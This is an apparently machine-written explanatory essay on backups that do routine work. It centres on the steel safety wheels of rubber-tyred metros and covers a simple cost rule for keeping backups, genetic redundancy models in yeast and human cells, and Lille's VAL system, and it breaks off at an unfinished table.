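# Backups that also do routine work: steel wheels on rubber-tyred metros and fallback controllers for learned systems

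## How rubber-tyred metros use their steel wheels

A rubber-tyred metro is an urban railway whose trains roll on pneumatic tyres. Paris opened the first such line in 1956, and Montreal, Mexico City, Santiago, Lyon and Marseille later built metros on the same pattern. Trains of this type also have an ordinary steel railway wheel beside each load-carrying tyre, held a little above an ordinary rail. If a tyre goes flat, the steel wheel next to it comes down onto the rail and carries the load. The steel wheels also guide every train through every switch, the movable section of track that sends a train one way or another.

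Parts that exist only for emergencies cost money every day and rarely earn it back, so they are an obvious target for cuts. The steel wheels raise the question of whether everyday work protects such a part from removal, and whether it also keeps the part fit for the emergency. The *primary* is the part that does the main job in normal operation. On a rubber-tyred metro, the main job is carrying the train, and the load tyres do it. The *backup* takes over the main job when the primary fails. *Routine work* is any job the backup does when nothing has failed.

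A similar question comes up for machines under computer control. A *controller* is the part of a machine, nowadays mostly software, that turns sensor readings into commands for motors, brakes or rudders. A *learned controller* is one whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings are determined by training rather than by a designer. A *fallback controller* is a conventional, hand-designed controller that engineers keep as a backup, ready to take over from the learned controller, which is the primary. The comparison with metro wheels is an analogy, not an engineering finding, and it does not appear in any metro source. How far it holds depends on the details of both machines, and the wheels are easier to describe.

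### The parts

The fullest official description of a Paris-type metro is in *Rapport d’enquête technique sur le déraillement d’une rame de métro* (2020), by BEA-TT, the French bureau that investigates land-transport accidents. It covers the Marseille metro, which has two mostly underground lines totalling 21.5 kilometres and four-car trains of a 1976 design that run at up to 80 km/h.

The track looks like a normal railway with extra equipment on both sides. Two steel rails of ordinary profile lie in the middle. Just outside them are two roll ways, flat strips on which the load tyres roll. The roll ways are metal in Mexico City and mostly concrete in Montreal. Two guide bars, mounted on insulators further out, keep the train in line and supply it with electricity at 750 volts.

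Each car rests on two bogies, the wheeled frames under its ends. A bogie has upright load tyres on its axles, like those of a lorry, and smaller horizontal tyres at its corners that press sideways against the guide bars. Sliding contacts on the powered bogies draw current from the same bars. Dufour writes in *The principle behind the rubber-tired metro*, a transit enthusiast's guide to the Montreal metro, that the operator fills the load tyres with nitrogen, partly to guard against fire and partly to stop the metal inside the tyres from corroding.

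Each load tyre also has a matching steel wheel. STRMTG, the French safety regulator, says in *Metros and metro networks* that these wheels sit just above the rails while the train runs normally. Their flanges, the raised rims that keep railway wheels against the rail, are deeper than usual. Dufour explains that because the wheels ride above the rails, flanges of ordinary depth would not reach the moving parts of a switch.

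### One train on plain track, at a switch and with a flat tyre

On plain track, the load tyres carry the weight of the cars and transmit the driving and braking forces to the roll ways. The horizontal tyres guide the train. The steel wheels turn with the load tyres and, in Marseille, do not touch anything.

Mexico City seems to use the steel wheels slightly differently. Metro de la Ciudad de México's *Especificaciones técnicas y funcionales para el suministro, puesta en servicio y mantenimiento*, a 2020 tender document for thirty new Line 1 trains, states that the flanges bear sideways on the rails in curves as well as in switches. BEA-TT mentions no such contact in Marseille's curves. The difference may be due to Line 1's tight curves, which have radii as small as 105 metres on the main track, but the operator gives no reason.

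Switches have no guide bars, because one of the bars would block trains taking the diverging route. The horizontal tyres therefore have nothing to press against, and the steel wheels guide the train instead. Each switch has a movable tapered rail, called the blade, which lies to one side or the other depending on the route. The wheel's deep flange rubs against the blade and follows it, as a flange does on any railway.

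The steel wheels take over only the guiding at a switch, though. In Marseille and Mexico City, the roll ways continue through the switch and the tyres still carry the full weight. BEA-TT states that trains there roll on the roll way, not on the rail, even in the middle of a switch. Trains take the diverging route slowly, at no more than 21 or 26 km/h in Marseille, depending on how tightly the switch curves. The missing guide bar also interrupts the electricity supply at that spot, but a train has pickup contacts on both sides of every powered bogie, so a gap under one bogie need not cut off the others.

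If a load tyre loses its air, that side of the bogie sinks until the steel wheel beside the tyre meets its rail and takes the load. No sensor or driver has to act. Texelis, which makes axles for these trains, mentions in its promotional history *A Success Story Built on Rubber-Tyred Metro* that the steel wheels also guide the train after a tyre failure. Texelis does not specify which tyres, but if one of the flat-lying guide tyres burst, the steel wheel's flange would probably be what kept that corner of the bogie between the rails.

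A train can ride safely on its steel wheel after a tyre goes flat, so without a detector the flat tyre could go unnoticed. Dufour describes a mechanical detector on the train. When the steel wheel drops to the rail, its flange pushes against a contact and sets off an alarm. Marseille has a trackside detector on each line, which tests for soft tyres, measures the electrical resistance of the sliding contacts under the train and checks that nothing hangs too low. If a train fails the test, the signal ahead stays red. If a tyre deflates just after passing a fixed detector, the detector can't catch it until the train comes round again.

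### How often tyres fail

Official figures on tyre failures are scarce. BEA-TT calls punctured and soft tyres rare in Marseille but gives no number. STRMTG compiles yearly safety statistics from every French operator. Fasquel (2025), in *Rapport annuel 2024*, tabulates three derailments, 740 passenger falls and ten collisions with obstacles, among other events, but lists burst load tyres and guide tyres separately, as events that deserve attention but stay outside the statistics. Operators analyse them in their own annual reports, and Fasquel sees no point in a national analysis.

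So there is no French total and no rate per kilometre, although 19 of the country's 31 metro lines run on tyres. Nine of the 19 are small automatic VAL lines, which have no Paris-style steel wheels; the other ten are in Paris, Lyon and Marseille. The same statistics do include a few tyre-related incidents. Operators recorded 76 objects that fell from the underside of trains in 2024, three of which were detectors for deflated load tyres. On 23 May 2024, a fire started at a tyre on line B in Lyon after a defective parking brake had stayed on.

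The regulator places tyre failures among events that hurt nobody, but we can infer little from this about how reliable the tyres are on their own. If the steel wheels support the train whenever a tyre goes flat, nobody would be hurt whether tyres failed once a decade or once a week. The best available estimate of how often they fail is "rare", a single word from an investigator who was writing about something else.

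The flanges on the steel wheels guide the train through switches, so a train that shuttles between two terminals needs them at both ends of the line, all day. On the morning in December 2018 when a Marseille train derailed, its driver had already taken it through three switches while turning it round at the Sainte-Marguerite terminus, and he reached a fourth as he left the platform. Even without a count of punctures, the steel wheels clearly spend far more time guiding trains than carrying their weight.

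### Jobs for the wheels and jobs for the rails

On a Paris-type metro, the steel wheels and the rails serve partly different purposes, so a good reason to keep the rails is not always a reason to keep the steel wheels.

| Job | Needs the steel wheels | Needs the steel rails | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the train on a flat tyre | Yes | Yes | After a failure |
| Guiding the train through switches | Yes | Yes | Every trip |
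| Giving the air brake a surface to press on (Mexico City, Paris, Montreal) | Yes | No | Whenever the air brake works |
| Carrying cars in the workshop (Mexico City) | Yes | Yes | Maintenance |
| Returning the traction current | No | Yes | Whenever the train draws power |
| Showing the signalling where the train is | No | Yes | All the time |
| Carrying works vehicles (Montreal) | No | Yes | Maintenance |

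The steel wheels of a rubber-tyred train hang clear of the rails, so they cannot do the two electrical jobs that wheels do on an ordinary electric train. The first is to return the train's current to the substation through the rails. The second is to help the signalling detect the train. An ordinary train's wheels and axles connect one rail to the other, which short-circuits a weak current in the track and so indicates that the section is occupied.

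Sliding shoes do both jobs instead. In Marseille, one set of shoes returns the traction current, and a second set of the same design keeps each car body at the same voltage as the rails. Both sets bridge the rails for the signalling. The fleet's 36 trains have 576 of these shoes, sixteen per train. Metro de la Ciudad de México asks for the same two kinds on its new trains. In Montreal, the operator investigated an incident on its Orange line and found stretches of rail with a roughened surface. STM's *January 14 incident* attributes the damage to the negative pickup shoes of its AZUR trains, which return the current. Without its steel wheels, one of these trains could still return current and be detected by the signalling through its shoes, but it could not get through a switch.

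Braking, by contrast, uses the steel wheels but not the rails. The clearest evidence is Mexico City's specification, which calls the steel wheels safety wheels and states that they also serve as drums for the air brake. Brake blocks press on the tread of each steel wheel, the surface that would roll on the rail if the two were in contact. This slows both the steel wheel and the tyre beside it, and the tyre's grip on the roll way stops the train. That fits with STRMTG's statement that the rubber-tyred wheels do the braking, since the train relies on the tyres' grip to stop even though friction at the steel wheels absorbs the energy.

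How much the steel wheels are used for braking depends on how the train divides the work between its motors and its air brake. On the Mexico City trains the motors do most of the braking. They have to be able to slow the train at 1.2 metres per second squared from 80 km/h to 3 km/h, and they feed the energy back into the line when it can absorb it. Below 3 km/h the air brake takes over, so every station stop ends with braking on the steel wheels. The air brake also acts when the driver or the automatic pilot commands more braking than the motors can provide, or when the electric brake fails. Emergency braking uses only the air brake, so the steel wheels are part of the emergency brake as well as the safeguard against a flat tyre. It slows the train at 2.0 metres per second squared, which would stop it from 80 km/h in about eleven seconds. The parking brake acts through the same brake units.

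Braking on the steel wheels is less well documented in other cities. Dufour shows a Paris bogie with brake shoes at its steel wheels, and reports that Montreal mounts its shoes on one side only, between the axles. BEA-TT describes how the Marseille trains roll, steer and draw current, but not what their brakes press on. These sources do not establish that every Paris-type train brakes on its steel wheels, or that all of Paris's newer trains still do.

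In Mexico City, the rails in the maintenance pits stand higher than the surrounding floor, so cars roll on their steel wheels while the tyres hang free. Staff can inspect or change a tyre without jacking up the car. The steel wheels there therefore sometimes carry a car's weight when nothing has failed, though at low speed and without passengers. On the tracks that lead to the workshops, the tyres run on roll ways again, but the single remaining guide bar is too far out to guide the cars and only supplies power. The flanges of the steel wheels guide the cars along the whole length of these tracks.

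### From the 1951 trial to Montreal

Trains ran on rubber tyres before metros did. In the 1930s France had the Michelines, light railcars whose tyres ran directly on top of ordinary rails. Dufour reports that they needed many axles, because the narrow top of the rail limited the load each axle could bear, and that track defects gave them flat tyres. Paris instead left the rails as they were and laid a separate, wider surface beside them for the tyres.

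Michelin made the offer to RATP, the Paris operator, in 1951. A consortium built a prototype, the MP 51, and RATP tested it on the short stretch between Porte des Lilas and Pré-Saint-Gervais, which had been closed to passengers since 1939 and was used to train drivers. In 1954 RATP ordered 71 cars of a production model, the MP 55. They entered service in 1956 on line 11, which RATP counts as the world's first metro on tyres. According to Texelis, the new trains reached 65 or even 70 km/h, compared with 45 km/h for the old ones. The main attraction on crowded lines was that trains could run closer together, because they accelerated faster and stopped in a shorter distance. Lines 1, 4 and 6 followed between 1964 and 1974.

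According to Texelis, the new trains had steel wheels beside their tyres so that they could run on conventional rails as well as on the new track. Dufour says RATP kept the rails so that older trains could still use the track and so that the rails could support a train with a flat tyre. While a line was being converted, having both the steel wheels and the rails let the operator run old and new trains over the same track instead of replacing everything at once. In Paris, then, tyres were added to an older steel-wheeled system, rather than steel wheels being added as a backup to a finished rubber-tyred train.

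Mixed running is a reason for steel wheels and rails only until the last old train has left a line. It never applied in Montreal, which opened in 1966 as the first network to run entirely on tyres and had no old trains to accommodate. Montreal still laid standard-gauge rails and fitted its trains with steel wheels above them. The switches and the risk of punctures are enough to explain that choice, although the design's success in Paris may also have played a part.

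According to Dufour, the roll ways in the early Paris installations stopped at the switches, whereas in Montreal the tyres carry the train all the way through. He gives no reference for this and does not say what carried the weight in Paris. If he is right, the steel wheels must have come down on the rails and carried the train across, because the tyres had nothing to run on.

An early Paris train would have tested its backup at every switch, with a full load of passengers, because the steel wheels carried the train there, as they must after a puncture. In Montreal, and in Marseille and Mexico City today, switches depend on the steel wheels just as much but use only their flanges, so a crossing shows much less about whether the wheels can hold up a train. The track also now has a more specialised shape.

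### The newest trains

Seventy years on, the steel wheels are still in use, though the evidence is firmer for some cities than for others.

The latest rubber-tyred model in Paris is the MP 14, which first carried passengers on line 14 in October 2020 and now also runs on line 11, the first line to use rubber tyres. Texelis, which supplies axles for 94 of these trains, describes deep-flanged steel wheels as part of rubber-tyred metro technology in general and presents the MP 14 as the newest generation of that technology, but it does not list that model's wheels specifically. The track is stronger evidence that the MP 14 has flanged steel wheels, because line 11 has had flange-guided switches since the 1950s and a train without flanges could not use them.

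Much the same reasoning applies to Marseille. BEA-TT describes the 1976 trains, which were near the end of their lives when it reported, and the city planned to introduce driverless replacements from 2025. At the end of 2024, Fasquel still listed the replacement among projects under way or to come. New trains on the existing track would use the existing switches, including four that the manufacturer Vossloh renewed at Sainte-Marguerite in 2015. The new trains will therefore need flanged steel wheels unless every switch on the network is rebuilt.

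Mexico City's tender for thirty new nine-car trains for Line 1 required steel safety wheels, each with a brake unit, on both powered and unpowered axles. The line is more than fifty years old, and the order would have been a convenient time to drop an old feature, but the operator kept it. The tender doesn't confirm how the finished trains were built. Still, a builder who wanted to leave out the steel wheels would have had to offer the operator another way through the switches, another way to move cars through the workshop and another emergency brake.

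## Why routine work should protect a backup from removal

Owners are generally more likely to keep a busy backup than an idle one, as Mexico City's order for new trains suggests. But "busy" and "idle" need tighter definitions, and the pattern is weakest when an owner orders new equipment.

### Two kinds of backup

A *load-bearing backup* does routine work that the system cannot do without, whereas a *standby backup* has no routine work and is used only when the primary fails. "Load-bearing" is meant as in "load-bearing wall", a wall that nobody can knock out without bringing down part of the house. The term doesn't refer to weight here, so the steel wheels of a Marseille train count as load-bearing even though they hold nothing up on an ordinary day.

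A backup is load-bearing if removing it on a day when nothing has failed would stop normal service, and a standby if service would continue exactly as before. Many backups fall in between because their routine work is useful, but the system could still run less well without it. For those, it makes more sense to ask how much the routine work is worth than to argue over the label.

Two other kinds of part are easy to mistake for these backups. One is a duplicate that shares the main job, such as the second engine on an airliner that can fly on one. Both engines propel the aircraft throughout every flight, whereas a load-bearing backup does a different job from the primary until the primary fails. The other is a part that people keep out of habit, with no routine work and no remaining failure to cover. Steel wheels would be such a part on a line without switches, if the trains had solid tyres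 and their brakes acted on something else.

Trains on a Paris-type metro need their steel wheels for routine service. Without them, a train could not get past the first switch, and in Mexico City it would also have no air brake.

A car's spare tyre is a standby. The car drives just as well without one, and many carmakers no longer supply it. Some drivers rotate a full-size spare with the other four tyres so that all five wear evenly. The spare then does a share of the work over the years, but the car still needs only four tyres at a time and could run without the fifth.

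Friction brakes on trains are harder to classify, because a part can be the backup for one job and the primary for another. When a Mexico City train slows from speed, the motors are the primary brake and the air brake, a friction brake, is the backup. The air brake also finishes every stop and holds the train when parked. Without it the train could not come to rest properly at a platform, so routine service depends on it. In an emergency stop the air brake acts alone, which makes it the primary for that job.

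### The argument and its weak points

The case for expecting load-bearing backups to last longer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Removing a backup saves money, and the saving is certain and starts soon.
2. The loss from having no backup is rare, and much of it often falls on people other than the one who decides.
3. Removing a load-bearing backup stops normal service at once.
4. A load-bearing backup therefore survives budgets that a standby backup does not.

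Much of the support for the first two lines comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who spent decades studying industrial accidents. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt past the first, staff cannot cope with the workload past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third. People constantly try small variations in how they do things, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But management pushes towards lower cost and staff drift towards less effort, and together these pressures move the work towards the safety boundary without anyone choosing this.

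Backups can make this drift harder to notice. When a system has several layers of protection, a breach of one has no immediate visible effect because the others still hold. Rasmussen concludes that such defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time where cost pressure dominates. He traces the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to choices about loads, passenger numbers, harbours, timetables and crew routines. People in different departments and firms made those choices at different times while trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see the whole situation.

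His account is about defences in general, so applying it to routine work is an inference, though a small one. If defences decay because nobody notices a breach, we should expect a part that would be missed at the next switch to be kept longer than one that would be missed only at the next puncture.

Each premise is open to objection, however. Removing the part may not save money, because someone has to redraw the machine without it, test the new design, get it approved and retrain the people who maintain it. For an inexpensive part, that could cost more than the part does. This objection is fair for small backups in existing machines, but it is weaker against Rasmussen's version of the argument, which doesn't require an accurate figure. Managers only need to know which changes would reduce costs, and five years without use is a strong hint that removing a part would.

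Owners who remove a backup also bear some of the resulting loss themselves. Courts award damages, insurers raise premiums, and a metro with a disabled train in a tunnel loses fares and goodwill. Regulators exist largely to make owners count losses that they would otherwise ignore. On Rasmussen's account, people underrate the loss mainly because they cannot see from their own desks which other defences have already gone, rather than because they are callous. Heavier fines alone would not help them see this. He argues that safety campaigns counter cost pressure only for as long as somebody keeps them up, and he puts more hope in making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people working near it.

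Removing the backup stops service at once only if the machine is already in use, and this is the argument's weakest point. An owner can design the backup out by giving its routine work to another part, usually in a new model. A metro operator decides whether to keep steel wheels when writing the specification for the next fleet or line, which is not yet in service, so leaving them out interrupts nothing.

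Finally, budget pressure can degrade a backup without removing it. Rasmussen's defences mostly wear down without anyone formally abolishing them. Taking the steel wheels off a train is conspicuous, but lengthening the interval between inspections is not. Some standby backups, such as ships' lifeboats, do no routine work but survive because the law requires them. The conclusion is therefore best read as a tendency among backups that face the same rules and budget pressure.

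### A rule for keeping or removing a backup

The argument is easier to check when it has quantities in it. Suppose a single owner decides whether to keep a backup, and write

- *K* for what the backup costs per year,
- *p* for the chance in a given year that someone needs it,
- *L* for the loss if it is needed and is not there,
- *w* for the share of that loss that the owner counts, between 0 and 1,
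- *S* for the yearly cost of getting the backup's routine work done some other way.

The owner keeps the backup if

*K* < *w·p·L* + *S*.

The left side is what the owner saves by removing the backup. The right side is the part of the expected loss that the owner counts, plus the price of a replacement for the routine work. A standby backup does no routine work, so its *S* is zero. This is ordinary expected-cost arithmetic, not a formula from the safety literature. The numbers below are illustrative and use *K* = 10, *p* = 0.01, *L* = 1500 and *w* = 0.3.

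| Backup (illustrative numbers) | *K* | *w·p·L* | *S* | *w·p·L* + *S* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | 10 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | Goes |
| Load-bearing | 10 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 | Stays |
| The same backup after a redesign makes its routine work cheaper to replace | 10 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 | Goes |

The standby backup in the first row is worth having, because its expected benefit to everyone together is *p·L* = 15 a year and it costs 10. But the owner counts only 4.5 of the 15 and so gains 5.5 a year by removing it, while other people lose 10.5. With the load-bearing backup, the routine work makes up the owner's shortfall if *S* is above 5.5. The owner then keeps the backup, despite caring no more about accidents than before.

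That protection is a by-product of the backup's routine work, and the redesign in the last row removes it. The redesign provides a cheaper way of doing that work, which is an improvement in itself, but the owner now gains 2.5 a year by dropping the backup. The owner's reasoning is sound at every step, but everyone else still loses 10.5, so the overall loss is 8 a year.

*S* also depends heavily on when the owner considers whether to keep the backup. For a metro in service, the alternative to the steel wheels is closing the line while engineers rebuild every switch, so *S* is close to the value of the whole service. For a line still being designed, *S* is the extra yearly cost of guiding trains some other way, which might be modest or even negative. The same part can therefore be safe from removal for forty years and then at risk during the few months when engineers settle the next design.

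The rule also has a gap, because it treats the backup as all or nothing, while routine work protects only as much of the backup as that work needs. Suppose 5 of the 10 units of yearly cost pay for strength that only the emergency job requires. The owner could keep the part but reduce its strength, saving 5 and giving up only the 4.5 of counted loss. The routine work would continue as before, so *S* would not affect the decision.

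On a metro, this would mean a steel wheel that can follow a switch blade but cannot hold up a full car. Mexico City has some protection against such a change. Its workshop rolls cars on their steel wheels, and the brake blocks press on those wheels at every stop, so a much flimsier wheel would soon cause trouble in normal use. Where the wheels only guide, the owner could economise on them further before normal use was affected.

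The rule also assumes that the backup works when the primary fails. If it works only half the time, it prevents only half the loss, so *w·p·L* should be halved.

### What the steel wheels cost

The published cost comparisons cannot provide real figures for the rule because they compare whole metros on tyres with whole metros on steel.

*Étude comparative de gabarits pour le métro de Montréal* (1961), by Montreal's own planners, is the fullest early comparison. It compares what cars from several cities cost to buy and run, then estimates the cost of building the tunnels. Among the results reported in MTL Blog's *Why The Montreal Metro Has Rubber Tires*, Toronto's steel-wheeled cars ran 5,587,000 miles for every million dollars of maintenance, while the rubber-tyred cars in Paris ran 2,688,000. Maintenance therefore cost roughly 18 cents a mile in Toronto and 37 cents in Paris. The planners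 attributed the gap to tyre wear and the greater number of parts in rubber-tyred trains. These trains also used more energy, but they could climb steeper slopes, which allowed shallower and cheaper construction. In one projection for a 14.7-mile network, a small-profile rubber-tyred system was almost 10 per cent cheaper to build than one with a larger profile.

The steel wheels are presumably among the extra parts behind the 19-cent difference, along with the guide tyres, but their share of it is unknown. Dufour also reports that converting existing lines to tyres proved uneconomic, partly because steel-wheeled trains had meanwhile improved, but that finding too concerns the technology as a whole. An operator needs such figures to choose between rubber and steel, but needs different ones to decide whether a rubber-tyred train should keep its steel wheels.

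*S* and *p* are no better known. The price of guiding a Paris-type train through a switch by other means is not public, and punctures are described only as "rare". So nobody outside the operators can apply the rule to a metro, and it only shows which quantities matter.

In the 1961 study, the planners wrote that the steel wheel has to guide the car through switches and also serves as a safety measure in case of punctures. They put guiding first, as a requirement, which is the order one would expect if the wheels were essential because of their routine work. But this is a single sentence in a presentation about car sizes, so it is weak evidence of how anyone reached a decision.

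### Redundant genes

Biologists have studied a similar problem with far more data and proper mathematics. A cell sometimes duplicates a gene by mistake when it copies its DNA, and its descendants carry two genes that do the same job, either of which they could lose without harm. Sooner or later a mutation damages one, the other still does the job, and the damaged copy can spread through the population by chance. *Exploring whole-genome duplicate gene retention with complex genetic interaction analysis* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2020) reports that most duplicates disappear this way. A redundant gene is much like a standby backup, because an organism that has lost it does fine until the other gene fails.

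Duplicate genes can nevertheless remain substantially redundant for about 100 million years. Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008) found this by deleting one or both genes in many yeast pairs and measuring how fast the yeast grew.

In 1997 Martin Nowak and colleagues worked out conditions under which redundancy can last. *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes* (Krakauer and Nowak, 1999) reviews them alongside related models. In the 1997 model, each organism in a large population carries two genes, A and B, and dies if neither can do an essential job. Mutation destroys A at a rate *u*<sub>A</sub> per generation and B at a rate *u*<sub>B</sub>.

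If genes A and B do the same job equally well, the redundancy does not last. Selection eliminates whichever gene mutates more often, and if the rates are equal, chance eventually eliminates one of them. Both can survive if A does the job slightly better but is also disabled by mutation more often. Selection then favours A while it works, and favours B in organisms whose A has been disabled.

The model closest to the steel wheels gives B a second job. A does job 1. B does job 2, which nothing else can do, and can also do job 1, though less well than A. In the terms used for metros, A is the primary, B is the backup and job 2 is B's routine work. Let *v* be the rate at which mutation destroys B's ability to do job 1. Redundancy lasts if

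*u*<sub>A</sub> > *v*,

that is, if mutation spoils B's version of job 1 less often than it spoils A. The reason is a balance between two flows. In each generation a fraction *u*<sub>A</sub> of organisms lose A, and they depend on B to do job 1, which gives selection something to act on. Meanwhile a fraction *v* lose B's version of job 1 and pay almost nothing for it as long as A works. If the first flow is the larger, the overlap persists.

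Job 2 keeps B in the genome because an organism without B is immediately at a disadvantage. But job 2 does not necessarily preserve B's ability to do job 1, since selection would barely act against a mutation that ruined only that ability. The cost rule has the same gap, because an owner could keep the part but reduce its emergency strength.

Krakauer and Nowak also give a condition for a pure standby. Suppose that A sometimes fails during an organism's life, through an error in development that its offspring do not inherit, and that this happens with probability *d*<sub>A</sub>. B is then worth having in a fraction *d*<sub>A</sub> of lives, and it lasts if *u*<sub>B</sub> < *d*<sub>A</sub>. For A to last as well, it must mutate less often than B suffers errors of its own. So redundancy without routine work can be stable, provided the primary fails often enough. With *n* identical genes,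 each with mutation rate *u* and error rate *d*, the condition becomes

*n* < 1 + ln *u* / ln *d*.

The last gene matters only when all the others have failed together, which happens with probability *d*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. For that gene to last, this probability has to exceed *u*. With a made-up mutation rate *u* of one in a million and error rate *d* of one in a hundred, *n* must be less than 4, so three copies could last and a fourth would decay. Krakauer and Nowak compare this kind of redundancy with the duplicate flight systems of aircraft. This redundancy corresponds to the *w·p·L* term in the cost rule, and the model with two jobs corresponds to *S*.

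### Tests in yeast, worms and human cells

The idea that a gene's separate job preserves its spare ability is called the "piggyback" mechanism. In 2008, biologists who compared the family trees of genes in yeast and in the roundworm *C. elegans* reported that redundancy is often stable. In several cases, two genes had kept a shared function since animals, plants and fungi diverged more than a billion years ago. The biologists suggested the piggyback mechanism as one explanation. The ages of the gene pairs are consistent with it but cannot by themselves rule out the alternatives. *Yeast cell fate control by temporal redundancy modulation of transcription factor paralogs* lists it among several possible explanations, all of which require the two genes to differ in some respect.

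Kuzmin and colleagues came closer to testing this. An ancestor of baker's yeast duplicated its entire genome about 100 million years ago, and 551 of the resulting gene pairs survive. The team took 240 pairs that yeast can live without and built strains lacking one gene, the other, or both. They crossed these with about 1,200 other mutant strains and measured growth by colony size. If a third mutation does unexpected harm only when both members of a pair are missing, the two must have been backing each other up, whereas if it does so when just one is missing, that gene had a function of its own.

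Of the 161 pairs with enough interactions to measure, 114 had mostly diverged in function and 47 still overlapped heavily. In one overlapping pair, MRS3 and MRS4 both carry iron into the mitochondria, and MRS3 can also carry copper. The two proteins in an overlapping pair also tended to have evolved under similar constraints at corresponding positions.

To find out how overlap could persist, the team simulated artificial genes of fixed length, with several functions assigned to stretches that could overlap. They duplicated each gene and added damaging mutations at random until neither copy could take another without losing an essential function. When the functions sat on separate stretches, the two copies usually divided the work between them. Heavy overlap often left only one surviving gene, because a single mutation could ruin most of a copy at once. With moderate overlap, some pairs ended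 up with each copy doing its own job and both keeping a shared one, because any mutation that hit the shared stretch would have damaged the separate jobs too. The University of Minnesota's plain-language account of the work, *When two are better than one* (2020), describes such duplicates as "simply stuck".

This matches the steel wheels better than simply saying that B has a second job. In the simulation, the spare ability is preserved because the same stretch of gene serves both jobs, so any damage to one also damages the other. By analogy, an emergency ability should be safest where it depends on the same material as the routine work. Guiding requires only the depth of a steel wheel's flange, but carrying a car on a flat tyre requires much more.

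The evidence from human cells is weaker. In *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026) disabled 678 gene pairs and combined the results with those of four earlier screens. Only about 2 per cent of pairs compensated for each other across a wide range of cell types, and the share was similar among old and young pairs. That similarity fits poorly with the view that redundancy is just a passing phase after duplication. But a direct test for the shared constraints that the yeast work would predict was only just statistically significant (*P* = 0.045), and it was not significant in the most tightly controlled subset (*P* = 0.089). How broadly the genes were active across tissues predicted compensation better. Some old pairs may survive because the cell needs the combined output of both genes, in which case they are duplicates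 sharing one job rather than backups that also do routine work.

Male germ cells temporarily shut down the X chromosome, and some of the genes on it have a copy on another chromosome that fills in. In the same screens, Shen and colleagues found broad compensation in about 14 per cent of gene pairs whose copy came from the X chromosome, and in none of the pairs whose copy came from elsewhere. They propose that the copies first became useful in the germ line and later became active throughout the body. If that is right, the backups had steady work because the primaries were regularly shut down. In mammals, two such copies remain even though the original genes have been lost.

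As a rival to the piggyback idea, Kafri, Springer and Pilpel (2009), in *Genetic Redundancy*, propose that overlap is often useful in its own right while both genes are working. If one gene represses the other, a chance dip in the first allows the second to rise, which keeps their total output steady. Cover for a lost gene would then be a side effect of damping everyday fluctuations. They concede that this is hard to prove, because it means separating the benefits of the overlap from the benefits of whatever else the two genes do. If they are right about many pairs, those genes are more like partners in a shared task than a working gene and its spare.

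### What does not carry over to engineering

Apart from Krakauer and Nowak's remark about flight systems, the comparison between genes and machines here is an analogy, and it fails in some important ways.

A standby backup in a company is more exposed to removal than a redundant gene, because mutations occur at random while managers cutting a budget look for idle parts. But people, unlike natural selection, can foresee a rare emergency and protect a standby by law before anyone has needed it, as they do with lifeboats.

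Who bears the loss also differs. An organism that loses both genes dies, so *w* is 1 in the cost rule. A metro operator or a carmaker can shift part of the loss to passengers, drivers or the public, and the genetic models have no term for that. They may therefore overestimate how likely a backup is to be kept when other people would bear the loss from its removal.

The models also describe what happens to the proportions of genes in large populations over very many generations. An operator orders a fleet perhaps once in thirty or forty years. Stability in the geneticists' sense is little help in predicting a single procurement decision, which one persuasive engineer or one bad financial quarter could determine.

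Most importantly, yeast cannot redesign itself. Two functions that share a stretch of gene stay together unless a lucky series of mutations separates them without killing the cell along the way. Engineers can separate two jobs on paper and test the result before any train depends on it. Designers combined guiding, emergency support and, in some cities, braking in the steel wheels, and they could separate those jobs again.

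## Backups that were removed, and what replaced their routine work

Engineers have already separated backup duty from routine work. Lille, Sapporo and Busan run metros on rubber tyres without railway wheels, and carmakers and shipowners have also removed backups. The table sorts these cases by whether the backup did essential routine work and whether it was kept.

| | Kept | Removed, or left out of a new design |
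|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing backup | Steel wheels on Paris-type metros | Steel wheels on the metros of Lille, Sapporo and Busan; sails on ocean steamships |
| Standby backup | The clutch behind the Infiniti Q50's electronic steering | The spare tyre in many new cars; the steering column in a few later cars |

The cases are instructive examples rather than a sample, so they show what can happen to a backup but not how often. Sails are hard to classify as a backup because they were essential on some early voyages and only useful on later ones.

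### How Lille does without railway wheels

Accounts of VAL, the small driverless metro that the French company Matra developed for Lille, differ on how the trains are guided. Some general descriptions mention a single central rail, but the engineering documents describe two guide rails at the sides, with a channel in the middle only at switches. *Interim Assessment of the VAL Automated Guideway Transit System* (Anagnostopoulos, 1981) gives the fullest account. It comes from a US government team that watched tests of the first production trains in August 1980, and Matra supplied most of the technical description.

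On plain track, a VAL train works much like a Paris-type train. Load tyres carry it along two concrete strips, and horizontal tyres press outwards against the steel guide rails. But each car has two pivoting axles instead of bogies, the train has no railway wheels, and the track has no ordinary rails in the middle.

For switches, each axle has two upright steel wheels on the centreline of the train, one ahead of the axle and one behind. They are 32 centimetres across, about a third the diameter of the load tyres. At a switch they enter a channel 5 centimetres wide, flush with the road surface, and follow it onto the chosen route. A motor beside the track sets the route by bending a length of steel rail sideways, which takes three seconds including locking. The load tyres roll over the channel and carry the full weight throughout, as they do in Marseille.

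Matra's patent application confirms the arrangement. In *Dispositif de détection de dégonflement d'un pneumatique de guidage*, Ferbeck and Mimoun (1983) describe an axle with four horizontal guide tyres and two metal rollers that guide the vehicle through switches. A Lille contract notice, TED's *Voie métro*, also specifies "central guidance grooves" for line 1. These grooves may be the source of the story about a central rail.

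If a load tyre loses its air, a metal rim inside the wheel stops it from collapsing completely, so the car sinks only a little. A flat tyre could also push the train slightly to one side, making the steel wheels miss the narrow channel at the next switch. To prevent this, the channel has a funnel-shaped mouth 20 centimetres wide. For comparison, Ferbeck and Mimoun report that a flat guide tyre shifts the roller by 1 to 2 centimetres at a detector where the guide rails are slightly closer together than usual.

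On a Paris-type metro, the steel wheels and rails do more than guide the train and support it when a tyre goes flat. VAL's designers had to find other ways to do the remaining jobs too.

| Job | Paris-type metro | VAL in Lille |
|---|---|---|
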